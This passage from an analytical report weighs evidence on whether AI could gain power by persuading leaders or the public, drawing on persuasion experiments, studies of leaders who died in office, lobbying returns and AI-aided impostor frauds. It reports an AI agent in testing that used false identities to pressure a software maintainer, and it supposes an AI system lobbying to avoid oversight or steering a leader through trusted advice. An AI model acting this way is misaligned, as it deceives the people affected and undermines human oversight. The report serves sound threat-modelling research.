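Practising on these simulations is a crude version of rehearsing on a copy of someone's brain. They would mislead a persuader because they are too easily persuaded. Park and colleagues found the same tendency in five social science experiments, where even the simulations with the most information showed effects a median of 4.9 times as large as those in real people. A persuader who practised on a simulated minister would probably come away overconfident, but might still learn which of two arguments was better. The simulated and real effects had a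 correlation of 0.92 across the five experiments, though this again concerns averages, and five experiments is a very small sample.

### What knowing the person adds

If individual forecasts are weak, tailoring a message to an individual should not help much either. In the *Science* study of chatbots, Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways to personalise messages. They gave the model the participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it. They also trained models on conversations that included this kind of information along with age, party and other details, and trained the system that chose between possible replies to use the same details. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5. No method added more than a point in any of the studies.

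A simple model shows why the gain might be so small. Suppose a persuader has $k$ arguments that are equally good on average, and each one's effect on a particular person differs from that average by a typical amount $s$. If the persuader's forecasts of these differences have a correlation of $r$ with the truth, then choosing the argument with the best forecast gains

$$\text{gain} = r \times s \times m_k$$

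where $m_k$ is the expected value of the largest of $k$ random draws from a standard bell curve. The table uses an invented value of 5 points for $s$, since nobody can observe how the same person would have responded to each argument.

| Arguments to choose from | Gain when r = 0.2 (points) | Gain with perfect forecasts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

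With forecasts about as good as those of Peng's twins, even choosing among 100 arguments adds only a few points. The right-hand column shows that better forecasts could be valuable if people respond differently to the same argument. If they don't, $s$ is small, and no amount of information about a person would help much. We can't tell from the *Science* results whether the gain was small because the forecasts were weak or because people respond alike.

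They also understate the value of knowing someone, because the chatbot without personal data could get participants' views from their first reply. The experiment measured the benefit of having some of this information beforehand. That benefit would be greater for a letter or an advertisement, which can't be adjusted to the reader's replies.

Campaigns can also use information about people to decide whom to approach. Working America's experience suggests that this may help more than adjusting the message. But the organisation needed trials on many voters to learn whom to leave out, and someone trying to persuade a single minister can't run such trials.

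### Starting with well-connected people

An actor could also combine the two routes by persuading a few people and relying on them to persuade everyone else. Work on networks suggests that identifying the most influential people is less valuable for this than one might think.

Duncan Watts and Peter Dodds argued in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* (2007) that large cascades of opinion depend mainly on how many people are easily influenced. To see why, imagine that everyone has ten contacts and that a share $q$ of people will adopt an opinion as soon as one contact holds it. Each new convert got the opinion from one contact and can pass it on to the other nine, so on average they convert

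$$R = 9q$$

more people. If 10% of people are easily influenced, $R$ is 0.9 and the opinion dies out. An ordinary person who starts such a cascade converts about 10 people in total. Someone with 50 contacts converts about 50, which is better but still finite. If 20% are easily influenced, $R$ is 1.8, and an opinion that gets past the first few people can keep spreading until it runs out of new people to reach. An ordinary person can set that off too. The influential person's advantage is a larger start, but they can't change $R$.

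*Just a Few Seeds More*, by Mohammad Akbarpour, Suraj Malladi and Amin Saberi, compares careful targeting with choosing people at random and adding a few extra. Suppose an opinion takes off 90% of the time if it starts with the best-placed person in a network, but only 30% of the time if it starts with someone chosen at random. With $k$ random people, each an independent chance to start the spread, the probability that at least one succeeds is

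$$1 - 0.7^k$$

Persuading seven random people gives a 92% chance, slightly better than persuading the one ideal person. Mapping the network is therefore not worthwhile if it costs more than persuading six additional people.

Both arguments assume that a single contact can be enough to pass an opinion on. If people change their minds only after hearing the same thing from several friends, converts scattered at random may never reinforce one another. Opinions also may not spread at all. Coppock's corrected analysis found too little evidence to conclude that they had spread among New Mexico's legislators.

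The results also concern only opinion in a population, not authority in an institution. Seven randomly chosen citizens can't sign an order in a minister's place, so an actor who needs the minister's signature still has to persuade the minister or someone the minister listens to.

### Feedback during a conversation

Forecasts matter less when a persuader can try again. Suppose that only one of ten arguments would convince an official and the persuader has no idea which. A letter containing one argument has a 10% chance of success. A forecast that doubles this chance raises it to 20%. But someone who can try a different argument in each of seven replies has a 70% chance without a forecast, as long as the official keeps listening. The conversations in the *Science* study lasted seven turns on average.

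Hackenburg and colleagues' results give this idea some support, since their chatbots were more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message. Feedback may account for only part of this difference, because the conversations also contained more text and took more time. To isolate the effect of feedback, an experimenter would have to compare a chatbot that responds to what people say with one that sends prewritten replies of the same length.

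Their reward model, which picked the chatbot's replies, is an example of forecasting within a conversation. It didn't have to predict the whole conversation in advance, because it could update its predictions with each new answer the person gave. This is much easier than predicting a teenager's grades six years ahead. But the reward model was trained on conversations with members of the public, and no comparable collection of conversations with ministers exists.

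Feedback also has limits. Officials are practised at sounding interested without committing themselves, so a persuader may mistake politeness for agreement. An official who hears several arguments for the same proposal may start to wonder why the speaker wants it so badly. The most useful feedback, whether the official signs, may come too late for the persuader to adjust.

### Do leaders leave enough data?

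Heads of government and chief executives leave a much larger record than survey participants do, including speeches, interviews, votes and perhaps decades of decisions. Language models can already extract some information from such material. *The AI interviewer* cites research in which models inferred people's personality traits from ordinary chats, and another study that used GPT-3's representations of names to predict how the public saw the personalities of hundreds of public figures. The second finding is of limited use to a persuader, because a politician's reputation may differ from how they behave in private.

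More data of the same kind doesn't seem to help much. When Park and colleagues deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. In the Fragile Families Challenge, predictions based on thousands of variables were barely better than predictions based on four. So a politician's hundredth speech probably adds little to the first twenty, particularly if the same staff wrote all of them.

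Leaders' records do differ in kind from a survey, however. One of the four variables in the simple Fragile Families model was an earlier measure of the outcome itself or something close to it, and a leader's past decisions play the same role. A finance minister who has rejected every spending request for five years will probably reject the next one, and predicting that doesn't require a language model. But a persuader most needs help with decisions that the minister's record doesn't clearly predict, or where they want the minister to depart from that record.

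Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Most leaders have the first two traits, but only some are political moderates. The twins were less accurate on questions where people feel pressure to give a respectable answer, as politicians do whenever they speak in public.

An AI assistant working in a minister's office would have better data for predicting the minister than any of these studies used. It would see drafts, private objections and the advice the minister ignored, and each week it could compare its predictions with the minister's decisions. Nobody has published a test of how well a model could predict a person after a year of such access and feedback.

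## Historical records and case reports on particular decision-makers

Researchers can't randomly assign one president to be persuaded and another to be left alone, but they can study what happened when chance removed a leader from power, when a lobbyist's old boss left office, or when firms spent millions of dollars lobbying on a law. These records help show how much would change if someone did win over a leader or a whole public, a question most persuasion experiments leave open.

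### Leaders who died in office

Persuading a country's leader would achieve little if the country would follow much the same course under anyone. Comparing a country's fortunes under different leaders is a poor test of whether leaders matter, because the economy also affects who leads. For example, American voters are more likely to re-elect a president during a boom. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, therefore studied leaders who died in office from illness or an accident, because the timing of such deaths is unrelated to the economy. They found 77 such deaths between 1945 and 2000 and had enough data to use 57. These leaders were about eight years older than usual but otherwise broadly typical.

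For each death, they compared average economic growth in the five years before with the five years after. Growth goes up and down anyway, so they asked whether the changes around these deaths were larger than normal for the country. If successive leaders are unrelated in quality, the variance of the changes, divided by the variance that ordinary fluctuations would produce, is

$$J = 1 + \frac{T\theta^2}{\sigma^2}$$

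where $T$ is the number of years in each period, $\sigma$ the usual yearly fluctuation in growth, and $\theta$ the extra growth that comes from a leader who is one standard deviation better. If leaders make no difference, $J$ is 1. Jones and Olken found a value of 1.31. With $T = 5$ and $\sigma$ at 6 percentage points, $\theta$ is about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, which is a very large effect for one person. If leaders tend to resemble their predecessors, the true effect is even larger.

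Growth didn't rise or fall on average after these deaths, because some leaders had been good for growth and others bad. The deaths had a detectable effect on growth in autocracies, where $\theta$ was about 2.1 points, but not in democracies. The effect was strongest where the autocrat had no political parties or legislature to deal with. Inflation also changed after autocrats died.

The result for democracies rests on only 22 leaders, so it is weaker evidence than it may seem. Growth is also a demanding test of a leader's influence, because a prime minister could approve a surveillance programme or cancel a safety rule without visibly affecting national income.

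The study also offers limited help in choosing whom to persuade. Growth in China averaged 1.7% a year under Mao (from the start of the data) and 5.9% after his death, but any single case could be a coincidence. As *Leader Value Added* points out, Jones and Olken show that leaders matter in general but tell us little about any particular leader.

### Assassinations that failed by chance

In 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off, because bad weather had forced him to take a train instead of flying. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) collects 298 attempts to assassinate national leaders since 1875, 59 of them successful, and compares countries where the leader died with countries where the leader survived a serious attempt. Before the attempts, the two groups were similar in how democratic they were, whether they were at war and how long the leader had held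 power, so luck probably decided most of the outcomes.

An autocracy was 13 percentage points more likely to become a democracy within a year if the autocrat died than if he survived. The difference was 19 points after ten years but had largely faded after twenty. The deaths of democratic leaders didn't change their countries' institutions. A leader's death also didn't affect whether a new war began, although there was some evidence that it made existing small conflicts worse.

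Both studies suggest that a single person matters most where few institutions can overrule that person. Persuading an autocrat could therefore change a whole country, while persuading a democratic leader might not be enough, because courts, a legislature and the next election would still constrain that leader.

But losing a leader is a much bigger change than persuading one, because a successor makes thousands of decisions differently, while a persuader may change only one. The effects of losing a leader therefore probably overstate what a single successful conversation could achieve. They aren't a strict upper limit, since a persuader might talk a leader into something that no likely successor would have done.

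Assassins can also have a large effect with little control over it. Jones and Olken left out coups, in which the attackers want power for themselves, so their study can't show whether anyone gained power by killing a leader. About three-quarters of the attempts failed, and failures seem to have made democracy slightly less likely. Successes and failures together therefore had little average effect in either direction, though Jones and Olken consider this finding more speculative because attempts don't happen at random times. If failed persuasion similarly puts leaders on their guard, an actor who tries often and clumsily could end up worse off.

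### What a connection is worth

A persuader also has to reach the decision-maker, and in the American lobbying industry that access has a price. Many lobbyists used to work for a member of Congress, and they often claim that clients pay for their expertise rather than their connections. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) tested this claim by examining what happened to lobbyists' income when the politician they had worked for left office. A lobbyist knows just as much about tax law the day after a senator retires, so a sudden drop in income must come from the lost connection.

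Lobbyists who had worked for a senator brought in 24% less revenue after that senator left office. The drop came within six months and lasted. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues estimated the loss at about $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist, although this figure counts the full value of contracts that several lobbyists may have shared. They compared these lobbyists with others whose former bosses belonged to the same party and chamber but stayed in office, so a change in the party's fortunes can't explain the result.

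The loss depended on the politician's power. Lobbyists lost substantial revenue if their former boss had sat on one of the committees that control taxes and spending, but had no detectable loss otherwise. Clients were evidently paying for access to particular people with authority over particular decisions.

This doesn't show that the lobbyists changed those people's minds. Revenue measures what clients will pay, and clients may overestimate what a meeting achieves. In the randomised trials, briefings from lobbyists had no detectable effect on legislators. Lobbyists also kept about three-quarters of their revenue after losing the connection, so expertise, reputation and other contacts probably matter too.

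### Small changes in a law's chances

Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, found that lobbying has so little effect on what becomes law that it is surprising anyone pays for it. She followed 538 energy policies through the US Congress in 2007 and 2008. She tracked individual policies rather than bills because a policy can fail in one bill and pass in another. For instance, a tax credit for solar power failed as part of an energy bill, then became law as part of the financial industry bailout.

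Congress enacted 45 of the 538 policies, and 72% never reached the floor of either chamber. On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points. Kang estimates that a group lobbying without competition would have to spend at least $3 million to change the chance by 1.2 points. In practice, opposing groups cancelled out about a fifth of each other's direct effects.

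The spending can still pay off because the stakes are so high. The expected gain from lobbying is

$$\text{expected gain} = \Delta p \times V$$

where $\Delta p$ is the change in the policy's chance and $V$ what the policy is worth to the group. Kang puts the average value of a policy to a group at more than $500 million. A change of 1.2 points is then worth over $6 million, about twice the $3 million it costs. Across all the lobbying she studied, she estimates average returns of 137% to 152%.

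These returns depend heavily on Kang's model. Disclosure reports give each group's total spending but not how much it spent on each policy. Kang inferred those amounts by assuming that groups keep spending on a policy until another dollar would bring in only a dollar of expected benefit. Because the model assumes that lobbying groups spend sensibly, its results are not independent proof that they do.

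Her calculation also applies better to companies than to actors seeking power. An oil company can lobby on many policies, lose nearly every time and still profit on average. For someone whose plan depends on one law, lobbying only slightly changes that law's chance of passing. A larger budget or a more persuasive AI might have a greater effect, but opponents could use the same means.

Lobbying may have much larger effects on some laws. emLab, a research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, reports that lobbying reduced the Waxman–Markey climate bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, and that companies that expected to lose from the bill had more influence per dollar than those that expected to gain. This estimate and Kang's can both be right, because Kang's average covers hundreds of policies, many of them obscure, while Waxman–Markey was a major bill with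 powerful opponents.

It may therefore be easier to stop a law than to pass one. This would suit an AI developer, or an AI system, that wanted to avoid oversight, because it would only have to keep things as they were. Lobbyists may also prevent laws from being proposed. In *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment* (2015), Kang warns that her results don't show that a ban on lobbying would have little effect, because lobbying may influence which policies Congress considers at all, and her data only cover policies that had already been introduced.

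### Whether public opinion changes policy

Mass persuasion as a route to power assumes that governments respond to changes in public opinion. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page challenged this assumption in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), concluding that average citizens have little or no independent influence on American policy. If they are right, an AI could change millions of people's opinions without changing government policy.

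Their evidence came from 1,779 survey questions asked between 1981 and 2002 about proposed policy changes. Gilens had estimated support for each proposal among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, and checked whether it was adopted within four years. When he looked at each group separately, proposals with more support were more likely to be adopted. But people with different incomes mostly wanted the same things, so this couldn't show whose preferences influenced the government. He therefore looked at proposals on which two groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Whether these were adopted appeared to depend on support among the affluent, and not on support among anyone else.

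Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the rich win*, objected that the middle-income and affluent groups rarely want different outcomes. In the same data, majorities of the two groups agreed more than 90% of the time. Reason magazine's *No, the U.S. Is Not an Oligarchy* reports that they took opposite sides on only 185 proposals. The middle-income group got its way on 87 of these, or 47%, and the affluent group on 53%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

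Policy can match public opinion without being influenced by it. In *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, a reply to an earlier critic, Gilens argues that ordinary citizens may often get what they want only because richer people happen to want it too. If policy follows the affluent, an AI that changed only the opinions of ordinary voters would not change policy, and it would have to persuade the affluent as well, or instead.

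The newest criticism is statistical. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that looking only at proposals on which groups differ can hide a real relationship. The invented example below, which has the same number of proposals in each row, shows how.

| Who likes the proposals more | Support among the poor | Share that become law |
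|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 20% | 30% |
| The affluent | 50% | 40% |
| The poor | 50% | 20% |
| The poor | 80% | 30% |

Within each pair of rows, proposals with more support among the poor are more likely to become law. But when all the proposals are combined, 30% become law at every level of support, so the poor seem to have no influence. Statisticians call this reversal *Simpson's paradox*. Enns found the same pattern in Gilens's data and in studies that had concluded that governments ignore women.

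Enns simulated a government that responded only to the affluent. Even with the paradox removed, the poor still appeared to influence it, because the groups' opinions were so similar. He calculates a correlation of 0.94 between middle-income and affluent opinion. Winship, in *There Are Really Few Disagreements Between Classes*, gives the figure from Gilens and Page's paper as 0.78. Enns concludes that we can't tell from the data which income group policy follows, and he doesn't claim to have shown that everyone has equal influence.

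We can also learn very little about the truly rich from these data. A family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, about as much as two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California. In the blog exchange *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated”* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman agreed with Enns about this but doubted that the political conclusion had changed much, since proposals that the affluent like more than the poor do still have a better chance of passing. Enns replied that this isn't always an advantage for the affluent. In 1986, for example, 17% of them and 6% of the poor supported a cut to Medicare, the health programme for older Americans. A better chance of passing that cut would not have served the 83% of the affluent who didn't support it.

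When Enns treated the public as one group and added the positions of 43 interest groups, public opinion and the positions of business groups both predicted what became law, and neither was clearly the better predictor. This gives some support to mass persuasion as a route to power, but it is only a correlation. Politicians and businesses may have shaped the public's opinions, or all three may have been reacting to the same events.

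Even if the relationship is causal, it is fairly weak. Gilens's first analysis used an equation of the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta \log\frac{s}{1-s}$$

where $p$ is the chance that a proposal becomes law, $s$ the share of a group that supports it, $\alpha$ a constant, and $\beta$ the strength of the relationship. His estimates of $\beta$ were 0.31 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent. Take a proposal with a 30% chance and 50% support. If support rose to 60%, its chance would rise to about 33% using the lower estimate and 34% using the higher one. Moving a tenth of the country would be an extraordinary achievement for any campaign, yet the proposal would still probably fail. Mass persuasion may be more powerful when it decides who holds office than when it puts pressure on people who already do.

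### Impostors and stolen authority

Recent reports describe people using AI to approach particular officials and employees. In most of them, the AI's role was to help someone pose as somebody else.

In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors were posing as senior American officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Two months later, the Associated Press and other news organisations reported on a State Department cable about an impostor who had imitated Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. An American official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed.

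A fraud against the British engineering firm Arup did succeed. In early 2024 an employee in Hong Kong, who had been suspicious of an earlier message, joined a video call with fakes of the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee then transferred millions of dollars to the criminals.

These cases are evidence about deception rather than persuasion by argument. The Arup employee didn't need a good argument for the payments, because the instruction seemed to come from someone entitled to give it. An impostor can therefore succeed without being more persuasive than an ordinary manager.

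The defences also differ. To stop an impostor, an organisation can check the person's identity through a separate channel and require a second person to approve large payments. Identity checks offer no protection against a genuine adviser who argues for a bad decision. The Arup fraud therefore shows that AI can help someone misuse a chain of command, but it provides almost no evidence about whether AI could convince a finance director that a bad investment was a good one.

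An AI system can also use false identities itself. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported that an AI agent being tested had used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused. A maintainer decides which changes to accept into a shared piece of software, and so is a key decision-maker on a small scale. One refusal is not enough to estimate how often such attempts would work.

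In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University published internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that works on AI and propaganda. The New York Times reported that the company had collected profiles of members of Congress and other Americans. GoLaxy denied the main allegations. The documents suggest that someone thought such profiles worth collecting, but they don't show that anyone used them to change a politician's mind. The profiles may not help much with that, because in the studies of digital twins, large amounts of personal data only slightly improved predictions of how people would react to new situations.

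### Leaders who consult chatbots

Unlike an impostor, a chatbot doesn't have to get past a politician's staff if the politician starts the conversation. In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. He said he asked them what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. After critics objected, his spokesman said he didn't share sensitive information with the chatbots.

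Earlier that year, the magazine New Scientist had used a freedom of information request to get the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on.

Both cases show that an AI can gain access to senior politicians without any effort of its own, whereas most outsiders in the field experiments could not reach them. Neither case shows that a chatbot changed a government's decision. Kristersson's questions also leave more room for influence than a request to tidy up a speech, because asking whether to do the opposite invites an argument, and the chatbot selects which examples and objections to mention.

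Prime ministers also have other advisers, who may mention what a chatbot omitted unless those advisers rely on the chatbot too. The risk would be greatest for decisions that a leader can make alone. The studies of leaders' deaths suggest that individual leaders matter most in such decisions.

### Why reported cases mislead

It is tempting to count the known cases and work out how often such approaches succeed. This would give the wrong answer, because people don't report every outcome equally. Suppose a share $s$ of approaches succeed, successes become public with probability $a$, and failures become public with probability $b$. Among the cases we hear about, the share of successes is

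$$\frac{sa}{sa + (1-s)b}$$

Successful fraud leaves money missing, so victims usually find out about it. Suppose that 5% of fraudulent approaches succeed, and that 60% of the successes become public but only 2% of the failures do, because most people delete suspicious messages. Successes would then make up about 61% of the known cases, and the method would look about twelve times as effective as it is.

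Persuasion by argument can produce the opposite error. An official persuaded by an AI adviser will usually believe they made up their own mind, and so will have nothing to report. If 30% of such attempts succeeded, but only 0.1% of successes and 2% of failures became public, successes would make up about 2% of the known cases, and the method would look almost useless.

These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But they show why we can't infer from the Arup fraud how vulnerable finance departments are, and why the lack of any known case of a chatbot steering a prime minister is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

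The statistical studies are more reliable here because they include failures. Kang counted the policies that died in committee as well as the few that became law. Jones and Olken counted the leaders who survived assassination attempts, although their list depended on newspapers reporting the attempts. A comparable record for AI would have to include every suspicious approach an office received, including those its staff ignored or refused. To detect influence by a trusted assistant, investigators would also need the leader's conversations with it and some idea of what the leader would otherwise have decided.
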